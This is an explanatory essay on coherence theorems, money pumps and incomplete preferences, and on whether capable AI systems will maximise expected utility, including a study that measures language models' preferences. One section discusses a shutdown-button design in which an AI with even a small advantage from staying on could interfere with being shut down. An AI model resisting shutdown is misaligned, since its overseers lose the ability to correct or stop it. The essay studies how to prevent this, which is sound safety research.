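Thornley had written that theorems, unlike money-pump arguments, need no substantive assumptions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had already criticised how people used coherence arguments, disputed this framing in the comments on the post. He answered that theorems usually have the form "Suppose X, then Y", where X is an assumption. He said theorems are distinctive because Y must be derived from X using only formal rules of inference.

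He then produced a small theorem of his own. Take a finite set of possible worlds and let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y. The amount is negative if somebody would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose that nobody can pump money from the agent, which means that no sequence of moves ending where it began has payments that add up to more than zero. Then, for any three worlds,

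if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0.

If A(z, x) were zero or more, the agent would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, and would return to x without getting its money back. That is a money pump, which we assumed to be impossible, so A(z, x) must be negative. For instance, an agent that pays $2 for the first move and $3 for the second must demand at least $5 to go back.

Shah acknowledged that a critic might reject some of the set-up's assumptions. It assumes that the amounts do not change over time and that somebody is around to run the pump. He also thought that it implicitly assumes completeness, because the function gives a number for every pair of worlds. Even so, an agent's preferences could have what we might call a gap. For example, the agent might want a dollar before it would switch in either direction between a world with more literacy and a world with longer lives.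 It has a number for both moves and nobody can pump it, but it will not pay to get from either world to the other.

Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but not that it was a coherence theorem in the relevant sense. It shows that an agent must avoid circular preferences to avoid a certain kind of loss, which is a much weaker claim than that the agent must maximise expected utility. He also defended his remark about assumptions. The statement that if James is a bachelor then James is unmarried is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so one can assert it without assuming anything about James.

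Shah's more important point was that informal statements of a theorem have to leave out some of its conditions. Many conditions are hidden in the definitions of the theorem's terms or in the kind of object a symbol stands for, as completeness was in his own example, and a writer has to choose the ones that matter to the audience. He therefore thought it unreasonable to say that a theorem does not exist because an informal statement of it omitted a condition. It would be fair to say that writers should draw attention to completeness, but he would rather have told them to argue for, or at least state, the assumption that an AI has goals or preferences. He had made this point before, and regarded Thornley's objection about completeness as a technical version of it.

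Thornley replied that writers who had the complete class theorem in mind could easily have added "with complete and transitive preferences", and would probably not have cited Cox and Savage alongside it. Thornley seems right about the citations, because adding an omitted condition would not turn Cox's theorem into a result about dominated strategies. Shah's defence works much better for the complete class theorem, where adding the missing condition gives a true statement.

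The two ended up agreeing that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, and that there is a theorem linking dominated strategies to expected utility for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous. One must argue separately that AI systems will be goal-directed, and Shah thought there were plausible arguments for this that had nothing to do with coherence. They did not settle whether other writers had made a serious mistake or had only spoken loosely, and Shah was not much interested in pursuing that question.

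### How the two arguments ran together

Part of the confusion comes from loose terminology. AI safety writers used "coherent" in several senses, and used "exploited", "Dutch-booked", "money-pumped" and "shooting yourself in the foot" for roughly the same misfortune. Someone who reads that an incoherent agent can suffer a sure loss, and that an agent who violates Savage's axioms is incoherent, will naturally infer that violating the axioms can lead to a sure loss. This doesn't follow, because "incoherent" means something different in each claim.

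The arguments also reach similar conclusions, so writers cited them as a group. Dutch books and Cox's theorem both lead to probabilities, while the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Wald all lead to expected utility. Thornley quotes a list of coherence theorems, labelled extremely incomplete, that includes Wald's theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments. A reader who looked up one of these and found no mention of loss could suppose that it appeared in another.

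Arguments like Gustafsson's, which go from money pumps to the axioms and then from the axioms to expected utility, are also easy to oversimplify. Without the first step, the theorem itself seems to show that every agent who does not maximise expected utility is exploitable. The step is easy to omit because economists and philosophers defend the axioms with money pumps so often that the defence can look like part of the theorem.

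Even attempts to clarify the terminology have left some of the confusion in place. A sympathetic reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who had heard only of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem misunderstood the debate, and proposed Wald's and Savage's theorems as the primary coherence theorems. The reviewer described these as showing, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources. This is a fair summary of Wald's theorem, apart from the omitted conditions, but Savage's theorem is not about resources.

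The reviewer nevertheless acknowledged that idealised financial markets do not throw away resources, yet in general do not behave like a single expected-utility maximiser. The known theorems also assume that there are resources the agent wants more of, so applying them to a given system requires a further argument. The reviewer concluded that nobody has yet discovered the "real" coherence theorem, and guessed that it would describe a market of expected-utility maximisers rather than a single maximiser.

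## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited

The theorems behind the argument about AI all assume completeness in some form, as do most of Gustafsson's money pumps. Showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid loss therefore requires a separate argument that preferential gaps can lead to loss.

### How a gap differs from indifference

Thornley imagines someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither to the other. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. If she were choosing between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to one pot would make her prefer that pot. An extra dollar probably won't make her prefer the egg to the album, and if it doesn't, she has a preferential gap between them.

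A person who finds an egg and an album incomparable is still not indifferent between them when she has to choose. If she tosses a coin and takes the album, her choice shows at most that she did not prefer the egg. Suppose she takes the album one day when she could have had the egg plus a dollar, and another day takes the egg over the album. If we read each choice as a preference, she seems to prefer the egg to the same egg plus a dollar. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data must say which of two alternatives they prefer and may not answer that the two are incomparable, so a fully rational person can appear to have limited rationality.

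Economists usually require choices to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing one option when a second is available and later choosing the second when the first is available. The woman violates this axiom if she takes the album when both the plain egg and the egg plus a dollar are on offer, and later takes the plain egg over the album. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes how Eliaz and Ok replaced the axiom in 2006 with a weaker condition, under which choosing an option reveals only that it was not inferior to anything else available. Incomplete preferences can satisfy this weaker condition. In the data from *Ever since Ellsberg*, violations of completeness and transitivity appeared together, a combination that no existing model had been tested against.

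Completeness may also demand less than it seems to. Nobody could hold an opinion about every possible pair of options, and Gustafsson does not think the axiom requires it. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. On this view, the woman with the egg has a gap in her preferences only if she would still have no ranking after comparing the two options.

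A standard example is someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and does not want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences might be incomplete, or they might be indeterminate. If they are indeterminate, she either prefers one career or is indifferent between them, but nothing determines which. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) claims that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if it permits only indeterminate ones.

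### Utility functions that have to agree

No single utility function can represent the woman's preferences. If the egg and the album had the same utility, an extra dollar would tip the balance, and if they had different utilities, she would prefer one of them. But we can use several functions and say that she prefers one option to another only when they all agree. Two are enough here:

| | Egg | Egg minus $1 | Album |
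|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Second utility function | 10 | 9 | 12 |

Both functions rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, so she prefers the egg. They disagree about how the album compares with either option, so she has a preferential gap between the album and each of them.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out how much of expected utility theory survives without completeness, an axiom that he called "perhaps the most questionable" of all and found hard to accept even as a norm. He showed that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that assigns a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But this function also ranks lotteries between which she has a gap, so we can't recover her preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004. If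 her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in the set.

The converse holds too. If all the functions in the set rank lotteries the same way, the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

An example of Aumann's, which Gustafsson reports, shows how incompleteness changes the measurement of utility. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. Suppose that all her utility functions give tea 1 and coffee 0, but give cocoa values ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. She prefers the lottery if the chance of tea is above 0.6 and the cocoa if it is below 0.4. In between, she prefers neither, and she is not indifferent at any chance of tea. With the violinist, we found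 a single chance of the orchestra post that was exactly as good to her as the teaching post, and used it as the teaching post's utility. The same procedure gives only a range for the utility of cocoa.

The method extends to events whose chances nobody knows. For example, a set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 can represent the beliefs of the woman who had heard of neither tennis player. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem and obtains a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state of the world. To represent an agent purely by pairs of a probability function and a utility function, Nau had to strengthen the axiom that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Duarte's *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (2026) adapts the approach to acts whose consequences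 are quantum measurements, and also requires every function in the set to agree.

These theorems show that incomplete preferences can have a precise mathematical structure, and that dropping completeness doesn't require dropping the other axioms. They don't settle whether incomplete preferences are rational or whether they make an agent lose money.

### The pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump against preference gaps in 1997. Suppose the woman owns the egg. Someone offers to trade her the album for it, and if she accepts, he will offer to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She knows about both offers from the start. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she might accept the first offer. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might accept the second. She would then have her egg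 back and be a dollar poorer.

An indifferent person cannot be exploited this way. If she swapped one pot of ten dollars for another, she would refuse to swap back for nine, because she prefers ten dollars to nine.

Mr. S. preferred to accept at every step of the pump that exploited him, but the woman with the egg can refuse either trade without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at each step, and permitting if rationality merely allows it. Chang's pump seems to be permitting at most. If the woman tossed a coin at each offer, she would lose the dollar one time in four, and an exploiter who kept repeating the offers could make a steady profit from her. But her preferences do not require her to choose that way, and she could avoid the loss by remembering what she had turned down.

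### Thornley's policy and proof

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the woman has traded the egg for the album, she will not pay a dollar to trade back. She can keep the egg or trade it for the album, and either way she doesn't lose the dollar.

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required her to choose something she liked less than an available alternative. Thornley argues that it never does, on three assumptions:

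- Her strict preferences are transitive.
- She knows in advance which trades she will be offered.
- She can use backward induction.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose she could have had A, but went on to a choice between B and C. The policy forbids B, because she prefers A to B, so she has to choose C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. She could have foreseen that both options would be worse than A, so she would have taken A and never faced the choice. The same reasoning applies when there are more than two options at the end.

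In the egg example, the policy forbids her from choosing the egg minus a dollar, which leaves her with the album. If she had disliked the album more, she would not have given up the egg.

The second and third assumptions are easy to grant when the question is whether her preferences are at fault, because if a trade takes her by surprise or she fails to think ahead, any loss may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning. These assumptions matter more for predictions about machines that will meet unexpected offers. One commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that he had replaced an assumption about preferences with others about foresight and the policy itself, and Thornley agreed.

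Like McClennen's resolute choice, the policy lets an earlier decision affect a later one, but it is less demanding. To keep the full professorship, a resolute Mr. S. had to refuse a contract that he preferred at that moment. The woman prefers neither of her two options to the other, so she only has to remember her earlier decision and use it to choose between them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that what Wald's complete class theorem leaves out is easy to supply. Someone with circular preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the circle, and someone whose preferences don't rank two options can be moved from either one to the other, whichever helps an exploiter complete such a circle. "Since you've got no preference one way or the other", Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't expect you'll be objecting". He thought that these two money pumps and Wald's theorem together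 formed a coherence theorem, which would refute Thornley's claim that none exists.

Thornley gave two answers. One is that the first pump supports only acyclicity, but the theorem needs transitivity. The other is that an agent with a preference gap between two options might well object to swapping one for the other if it follows the policy, because having no preference between them does not mean accepting every exchange.

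Another commenter tried to repair the money pump using an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If offered a choice between A and C, the agent will sometimes pick C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent who looked ahead would see that picking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would choose A at the start because it prefers A to that outcome.

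Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent whose behaviour was not dominated but did not fit expected utility. He was not impressed that Wald's theorem does not apply to agents with gaps in their preferences, because it also does not apply to a rock, if a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He also explained that the theorem's proof needs a single utility function to plot each policy as a point, and an agent with a gap does not have one.

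This explains why the theorem does not cover such an agent, but it does not describe the agent's behaviour, as Yudkowsky had asked. A third commenter came closer, with an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it has at least as many of each fruit, and that follows Thornley's policy. We can test this agent on the trades in Yudkowsky's essay, where Alice gave eight apples for two oranges, then sold one orange for two apples and another for three. After the second trade she had two apples and two oranges. If she followed the policy, she would refuse the third trade, because it would leave her with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than the eight apples and one orange she had already turned down.

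The example answers the objection about waste. It is less clear that no utility function could explain Alice's behaviour, since one that places a high value on having some of each fruit would also fit her trades.

A gap in an agent's preferences does not make it turn down bargains either. Someone who cannot compare an apple with a banana can still prefer a banana plus $10,000 to an apple.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

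Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is stronger and is meant to force the agent to pay. The woman again starts with the egg and gets up to four offers, and the series ends when she accepts one. Her gap must be wide enough that she has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, or between the egg and the album minus $1.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
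| Fourth: album minus $1 | Album minus $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third: album | Album | Egg or album minus $1 | Accept |
| Second: egg minus $2 | Egg minus $2 | Album, by accepting the third offer | Either |
| First: egg minus $1 | Egg minus $1 | Album or egg minus $2 | Accept |

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could then leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that she must accept the third offer. At the second offer she again has no preference. Refusing the first might lead to the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. If she still has no preference between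 the egg and the album after small amounts of money are added or subtracted, he can extend the series backwards until she pays a large sum at the start to be left alone.

The pump relies on a rule of precaution, that one should not pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything one prefers. Gustafsson derives the version he needs from Chang's pump and several other principles. In outline, trading the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar is irrational as a whole, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because she prefers neither option there and what she gave up earlier is irrelevant. So the first must be irrational, and because its irrationality does not depend on what she would choose next, it was irrational even if she would have kept the album.

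That last step oddly implies that the woman in Chang's set-up may not swap the egg for the album and keep it, although she does not like the album less than the egg. The rule of precaution treats her own later choice as if it were a hazard outside her control. Gustafsson acknowledges that rules of this sort seem less plausible when an agent is sure that she would not make the bad choice. He can apply the rule anyway because of the requirement that her actual later choices be irrelevant.

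Under Thornley's policy, the agent can be sure what refusing the first offer could lead to. If she has refused the album, she will not take the album minus $1, so refusing the third offer would leave her with the egg. If she has refused the egg minus $1, she will not take the egg minus $2. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg or the album. She prefers the egg to the exploiter's first offer and does not prefer that offer to the album, so nothing forces her to pay.

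Gustafsson would reject this use of the past, since he holds that only the outcomes still within reach affect whether a choice is rational. Even so, the woman can agree that taking the egg minus a dollar would be rational, considered by itself, and still have a settled habit of taking the album. The dispute is then over Gustafsson's assumption that two choices that are each rationally permissible cannot add up to an irrational sequence. This is a reasonable view about rationality, but it gives us no reason to expect that an agent with the habit will lose money.

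The pump also requires gaps to be symmetric. If the egg minus a dollar is not worse than the album, then some slightly worse version of the album must also not be worse than the egg. Gustafsson argues that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both alike. A possible exception is someone who cannot compare existing with never having existed, since it is hard to see how never having existed could be made slightly worse. He excludes such cases by limiting the theory to outcomes that a person could face in a decision.

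### Acting as if the gaps were closed

Another objection is that Thornley's policy, though it lets an agent avoid exploitation, gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the woman has given up the egg, she will always choose the album over the egg minus a dollar, just as if she preferred it. As she turns down more options, her past choices determine more of her later ones. Thornley accepts that her preferences could eventually become complete for all practical purposes. He says this happens only when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, she has turned down something she prefers to one of the pair. That could take a very long time, or might never happen.

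Chance makes the objection more serious. Suppose that a coin toss determines which choice the woman will face. After heads she can have the egg or the album, and after tails she can have the egg plus a dollar or the album. She has turned nothing down at that point, so the policy as stated lets her choose either option in both cases. Compare two of her plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
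| Egg first | Egg | Album |
| Album first | Album | Egg plus $1 |

Both plans give her an even chance of the album, but otherwise the first gives her an egg and the second gives her an egg plus a dollar. Every utility function in her set ranks the second plan higher. To avoid the first plan, she has to coordinate her choices after heads and after tails before she knows how the coin will land.

She could deny that the first plan is a mistake. After heads it gives her the egg, and she does not prefer the album to the egg. After tails it gives her the album, and she does not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against this defence. It holds that one gamble is better than another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers, and that rationality then requires her to prefer that gamble, even if she would not prefer its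 outcome after either heads or tails.

If we accept that view, an agent with gaps in her preferences begins to look like one with an exchange rate. Suppose that, instead of the coin, a wheel adds a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,000 to the egg, with each amount equally likely. If the woman plans to take the egg at one amount and the album at some higher amount, she could swap those two choices and have the same chance of each item, with more money. To avoid this, her plan must have a threshold, so that she takes the egg at or above it and the album below it. If the threshold were $400, an observer who saw her whole plan might conclude that the album was worth an egg and $400 to her, just as one can infer a price per life from Robert's spending on his hospital.

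John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preferential gaps make agents play dominated strategies. Sami Petersen tried to prove them wrong in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in 2023. His decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans as well as to single options. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks any that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. This rule would exclude the "egg first" plan.

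*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is weaker than transitivity. This condition guarantees that some complete and transitive ranking agrees with the agent's preferences and fills the gaps. Petersen proves that an agent who satisfies it and follows his rule never ends up with a dominated plan when the outcomes of its choices are certain. The result also covers chance events, but if the agent simply picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the probabilities of those events must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. This restriction is unnecessary if the agent uses backward induction. So preference gaps do not unavoidably lead to dominated strategies, at least for agents who know the structure of the decisions they face.

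One worry is that such an agent will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the "trammelling" concern. He and Eric Chen respond by distinguishing the choices that an agent's preferences permit from the one it actually makes. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this does not mean it preferred the hay, because it could have gone to the water without acting against its preferences. In the same way, we can predict the woman's choices once she has settled on a threshold of $400, but she could equally have settled on $300.

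A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent completes its preferences at the first step instead of over time. The objection seems largely right as a description of behaviour. When an agent knows every choice it might face and adopts one undominated plan for all of them, an observer can often describe the plan with a single utility function. But the incompleteness still matters before the agent adopts a plan. If we added a dollar to the album, someone with complete preferences and a threshold of exactly $400 would change that threshold, while the woman with a gap would have no more reason to change her threshold than she had to choose it.

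An agent cannot plan for options it has never considered, so when such options appear, its history might settle choices that its preferences left open, in effect completing those preferences. Petersen analyses cases without chance events and proves that in these cases completion occurs only if new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much completion can occur, and the agent's preferences between some options stay incomplete however many choices it makes.

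Other critics question why anyone should expect a capable agent to have gaps. They argue that if it is possible to build an agent that has gaps and follows Petersen's rule, it should be at least as easy to build an equally capable one with complete preferences, which needs no such rule. Thornley partly agrees. He thinks that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding much about it, may well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. But he disputes the further claim that an agent that starts out with gaps will later lose them because of money pumps. The policy and Petersen's theorems are strong evidence against that claim, since they describe how an agent can keep its gaps without losing money.

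### Gaps and the shutdown button

Whether preferential gaps can last matters for Thornley's proposal to design a useful AI that does not resist when people press a button to shut it down. The proposal relies on giving the AI a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing to run. If the AI were instead exactly indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down later, any small advantage of staying on, such as finishing one more task, would make it prefer to stay on and so give it a reason to interfere with the button. A gap can remain despite such small advantages, as the woman's gap did despite the extra dollar.

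If money pumps forced every capable agent to complete its preferences, such a design would fail as the AI became more capable. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* was written to remove that objection. But a gap in the AI's preferences only means that it doesn't prefer to interfere. The AI is still free to interfere, just as the woman is free to choose either the egg or the album, so the design also needs a rule for how the AI chooses when it has no preference.

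## Whether AI systems will be coherent, and what coherence would predict

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule let an agent keep its preferential gaps without losing money. Whether real AI systems will have gaps, cycles, or no violations depends on how people design and train them.

Omohundro expected machines to inspect their own designs and fix the faults they found. Bales is not sure that they will, and focuses instead on how AI systems are developed. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent. They keep and improve the most capable systems and abandon the others, and customers spend their money on the most capable ones too. Developers are also likely to use AI to write training data and find better training methods. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should make systems less exploitable, even if nobody involved has heard of the axioms.

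The case is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. Suppose training scores a warehouse robot on how many parcels have left by evening. If the robot moves a pallet from bay A to bay B, then to bay C, then back to bay A, it has wasted time and battery power. Training will weaken this habit even though nobody is trading with the robot. *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar argument about things that copy themselves. Those that never double back reach favourable situations more reliably, so they spread. Once they are common, they have a reason to exploit those that still double back, which increases the pressure against doing so.

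This argument works better against cycles than against gaps, because an agent with gaps doesn't have to waste anything. Training might close gaps for a different reason. Developers commonly train a "reward model" to predict the forced choices that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* discusses, then use its predictions to train a language model. If the reward model gives every answer a single score, it cannot represent a gap. But the language model could still have gaps, as long as it gives answers that score well.

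### What immunity is worth

Bales accepts that selection has some force, but he doubts that it will make AI systems fully immune to exploitation. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences even if none of its members has them. A democracy can also have circular preferences over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Presumably these cycles do little harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

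He also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. Intelligence may make the axioms harder to satisfy, because a creature that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. An animal that distinguishes ten foods has 45 pairs to rank, while a shopper who distinguishes a thousand products has 499,500.

Bales calls these arguments "handwavey", and the one about boards is particularly weak. Boards vote because their members disagree, which need not be true of the parts of a single AI system. His main argument compares the benefits of immunity with its drawbacks.

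An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will offer. To exploit Mr. S., the head of department had to know his preferences, want his money and have all three contracts to trade. If an AI had circular preferences about a rare mineral, only somebody with access to the mineral could exploit them. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from most of what people call exploitation. However consistent the victim's preferences are, an employer can underpay a worker who has no other offers, a fraudster can lie, and an investor can profit from knowing more than the seller. Anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI can probably find an easier way than a money pump.

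The warehouse robot example shows that a preference cycle can leave a system worse off even when no one exploits it. Bales allows for this, but thinks it gives a system reason to remove only the cycles it is likely to run into. He leaves open whether AI systems would exploit each other more effectively than people do. An AI that obtained another AI's source code might be able to work out that system's preferences, which a human swindler would have to guess.

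Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could spend on teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. And calculating expected utilities exactly can take an impossible amount of computation. A system that describes the world by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states to consider, and one that uses 300 facts has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some researchers conclude that no system could even behave *as if* it maximised expected utility, because it would still have to solve the same problem. Bales thinks this goes too far, since a system can use a coarser description of the world or an approximate method. But the system then loses some detail or accuracy.

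Another problem arises if AI systems design their successors. Suppose that an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences cannot share all three. If the successor prefers A to C, it will use resources to get A when it could have had C. The original AI prefers C, so it will regard this as using resources to make things worse. By its own standards, it therefore has a reason not to give its successor transitive preferences, provided that it cares about outcomes and not about which system brings them about. This counts against Omohundro's view that a machine with circular preferences has every reason to remove them.

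Bales judges that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. So instead of claiming that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, he claims only that development will push systems towards approximate coherence, mainly in situations they are likely to face, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

The weaker claim seems right, although nobody has measured the benefits and drawbacks, and the effort required of developers matters less as they become able to put in more. However, it gives us the least reason to expect coherence in unfamiliar situations, where we would most like to predict what a powerful AI will do.

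### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter. They asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs. A program chose new pairs by looking for outcomes that seemed close in utility and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

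A model might choose the kayak over a horse eight times in ten, so the researchers treated its utilities as random. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, then the model should choose the kayak Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The researchers found the values that best fitted each model's answers and checked them against its other answers. They measured general capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

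| What they measured | How | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average confidence in choosing one outcome over the other | Higher |
| Transitivity | Chance that preferences among three outcomes form a cycle | Lower, under 1% in the largest models |
| Fit | Share of other choices that the fitted utilities predict | Higher |
| Expected utility, stated chances | Average difference between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes | Smaller |
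| Expected utility, unstated chances | The same, for events whose chances the model has to judge | Smaller (correlation with MMLU score −0.68) |
| Acting on the utilities | Share of free-form answers that name the option with the highest utility | Higher, over 60% in the largest models |

If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate below 1% shows that the largest models have a fairly consistent ranking. But there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a 1% rate would still leave about 207,000 cycles to exploit. Many of these cycles may involve outcomes that the model finds almost equally good, in which case it would pay very little for each trade.

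The lottery results are evidence that a model's utilities are more than a ranking. In the violinist example, we used gambles to measure the distances between utilities. Here the distances come from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, so they need not predict its choices between gambles. They predict those choices more accurately in more capable models. In the test with unstated chances, for instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. But the researchers report an average error, which can be small even if a model still makes Allais's choices.

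The utilities also seem reasonably stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the questions were in other languages, contained typing errors or came in the middle of long records of programming work. In larger models, a linear formula applied to the model's internal activity predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence for the mentalistic reading, on which utilities are real features of the agent. However, a formula can extract information that the model never uses to make decisions.

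One of their findings might mean that more capable models are easier to exploit. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum due in t months is worth its face value divided by 1 + kt, for some constant k. An exponential curve, on which a sum loses the same percentage of its value with each month of delay, fitted much less well. Among the models whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, the hyperbolic curve fitted the more capable ones better.

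Hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences as time passes. Suppose that k is 0.2:

| | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,100 a month later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sums are a year further off | 1,000 / 3.4 = 294 | 1,100 / 3.6 = 306 | $1,100 |
| The $1,000 is due now | 1,000 | 1,100 / 1.2 = 917 | $1,000 |

An agent that is due $1,000 in a year would pay a dollar today to swap it for $1,100 in 13 months. A year from now, it would pay another dollar to swap back to the $1,000, leaving it two dollars worse off than if it had never traded. An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first swap. The pump also requires the agent to apply the same discount curve afresh a year later, which Mazeika and colleagues did not test. They took the result to show that the models place considerable weight on the future.

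All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so conclusions about the much more capable systems of late 2026 depend on the trends continuing. The study also relied on the preferences models stated between two options at a time, and did not offer any model a series of trades. It cites earlier experiments, including one by Yiting Chen and colleagues in 2023, in which language models behaved rationally in a few tasks, such as dividing a budget. Budget choices are harder to dismiss as mere opinions than stated preferences are, but Afriat's theorem implies that a model can pass such a test without having complete preferences.

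### What a forced choice can reveal

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. But a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it has a preferential gap, so we need to know how it answers when it has no preference.

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. When they count such answers as a 50–50 split, the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

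This is good evidence that the model has no preference between $3,000 and the car, but not that it is indifferent. Testing for a gap requires checking whether a *slight* improvement settles the choice, but the changes here were $7,000 and $2,000. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, and also at $2,900, it would resemble the woman whose choice between the egg and the album did not depend on an extra dollar.

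A good fit between utilities and choices doesn't rule out gaps either, because the variances can hide them. Suppose a model almost always chooses the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg, but splits its answers about evenly when it compares either one with the album. We can give the plain egg an average utility of 0 and the egg plus a dollar 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and give the album an average of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg more than 99.9% of the time, the egg plus a dollar over the album 52% of the time, and the plain egg over the album 48% of the time. The fit is nearly perfect, and the gap appears only as an unusually large standard deviation for the album's utility.

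If models were allowed to answer "neither", they might do so when they are indifferent, so an experimenter would still have to make small improvements to one option and see whether the answer changed.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Suppose that advanced AI systems do turn out to behave as expected-utility maximisers. According to Bales, this by itself would tell us nothing about what they will do. He gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump. But the agent might care about which item it has at each time. Let each penny be worth one unit of utility, and let the items have these values:

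| | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
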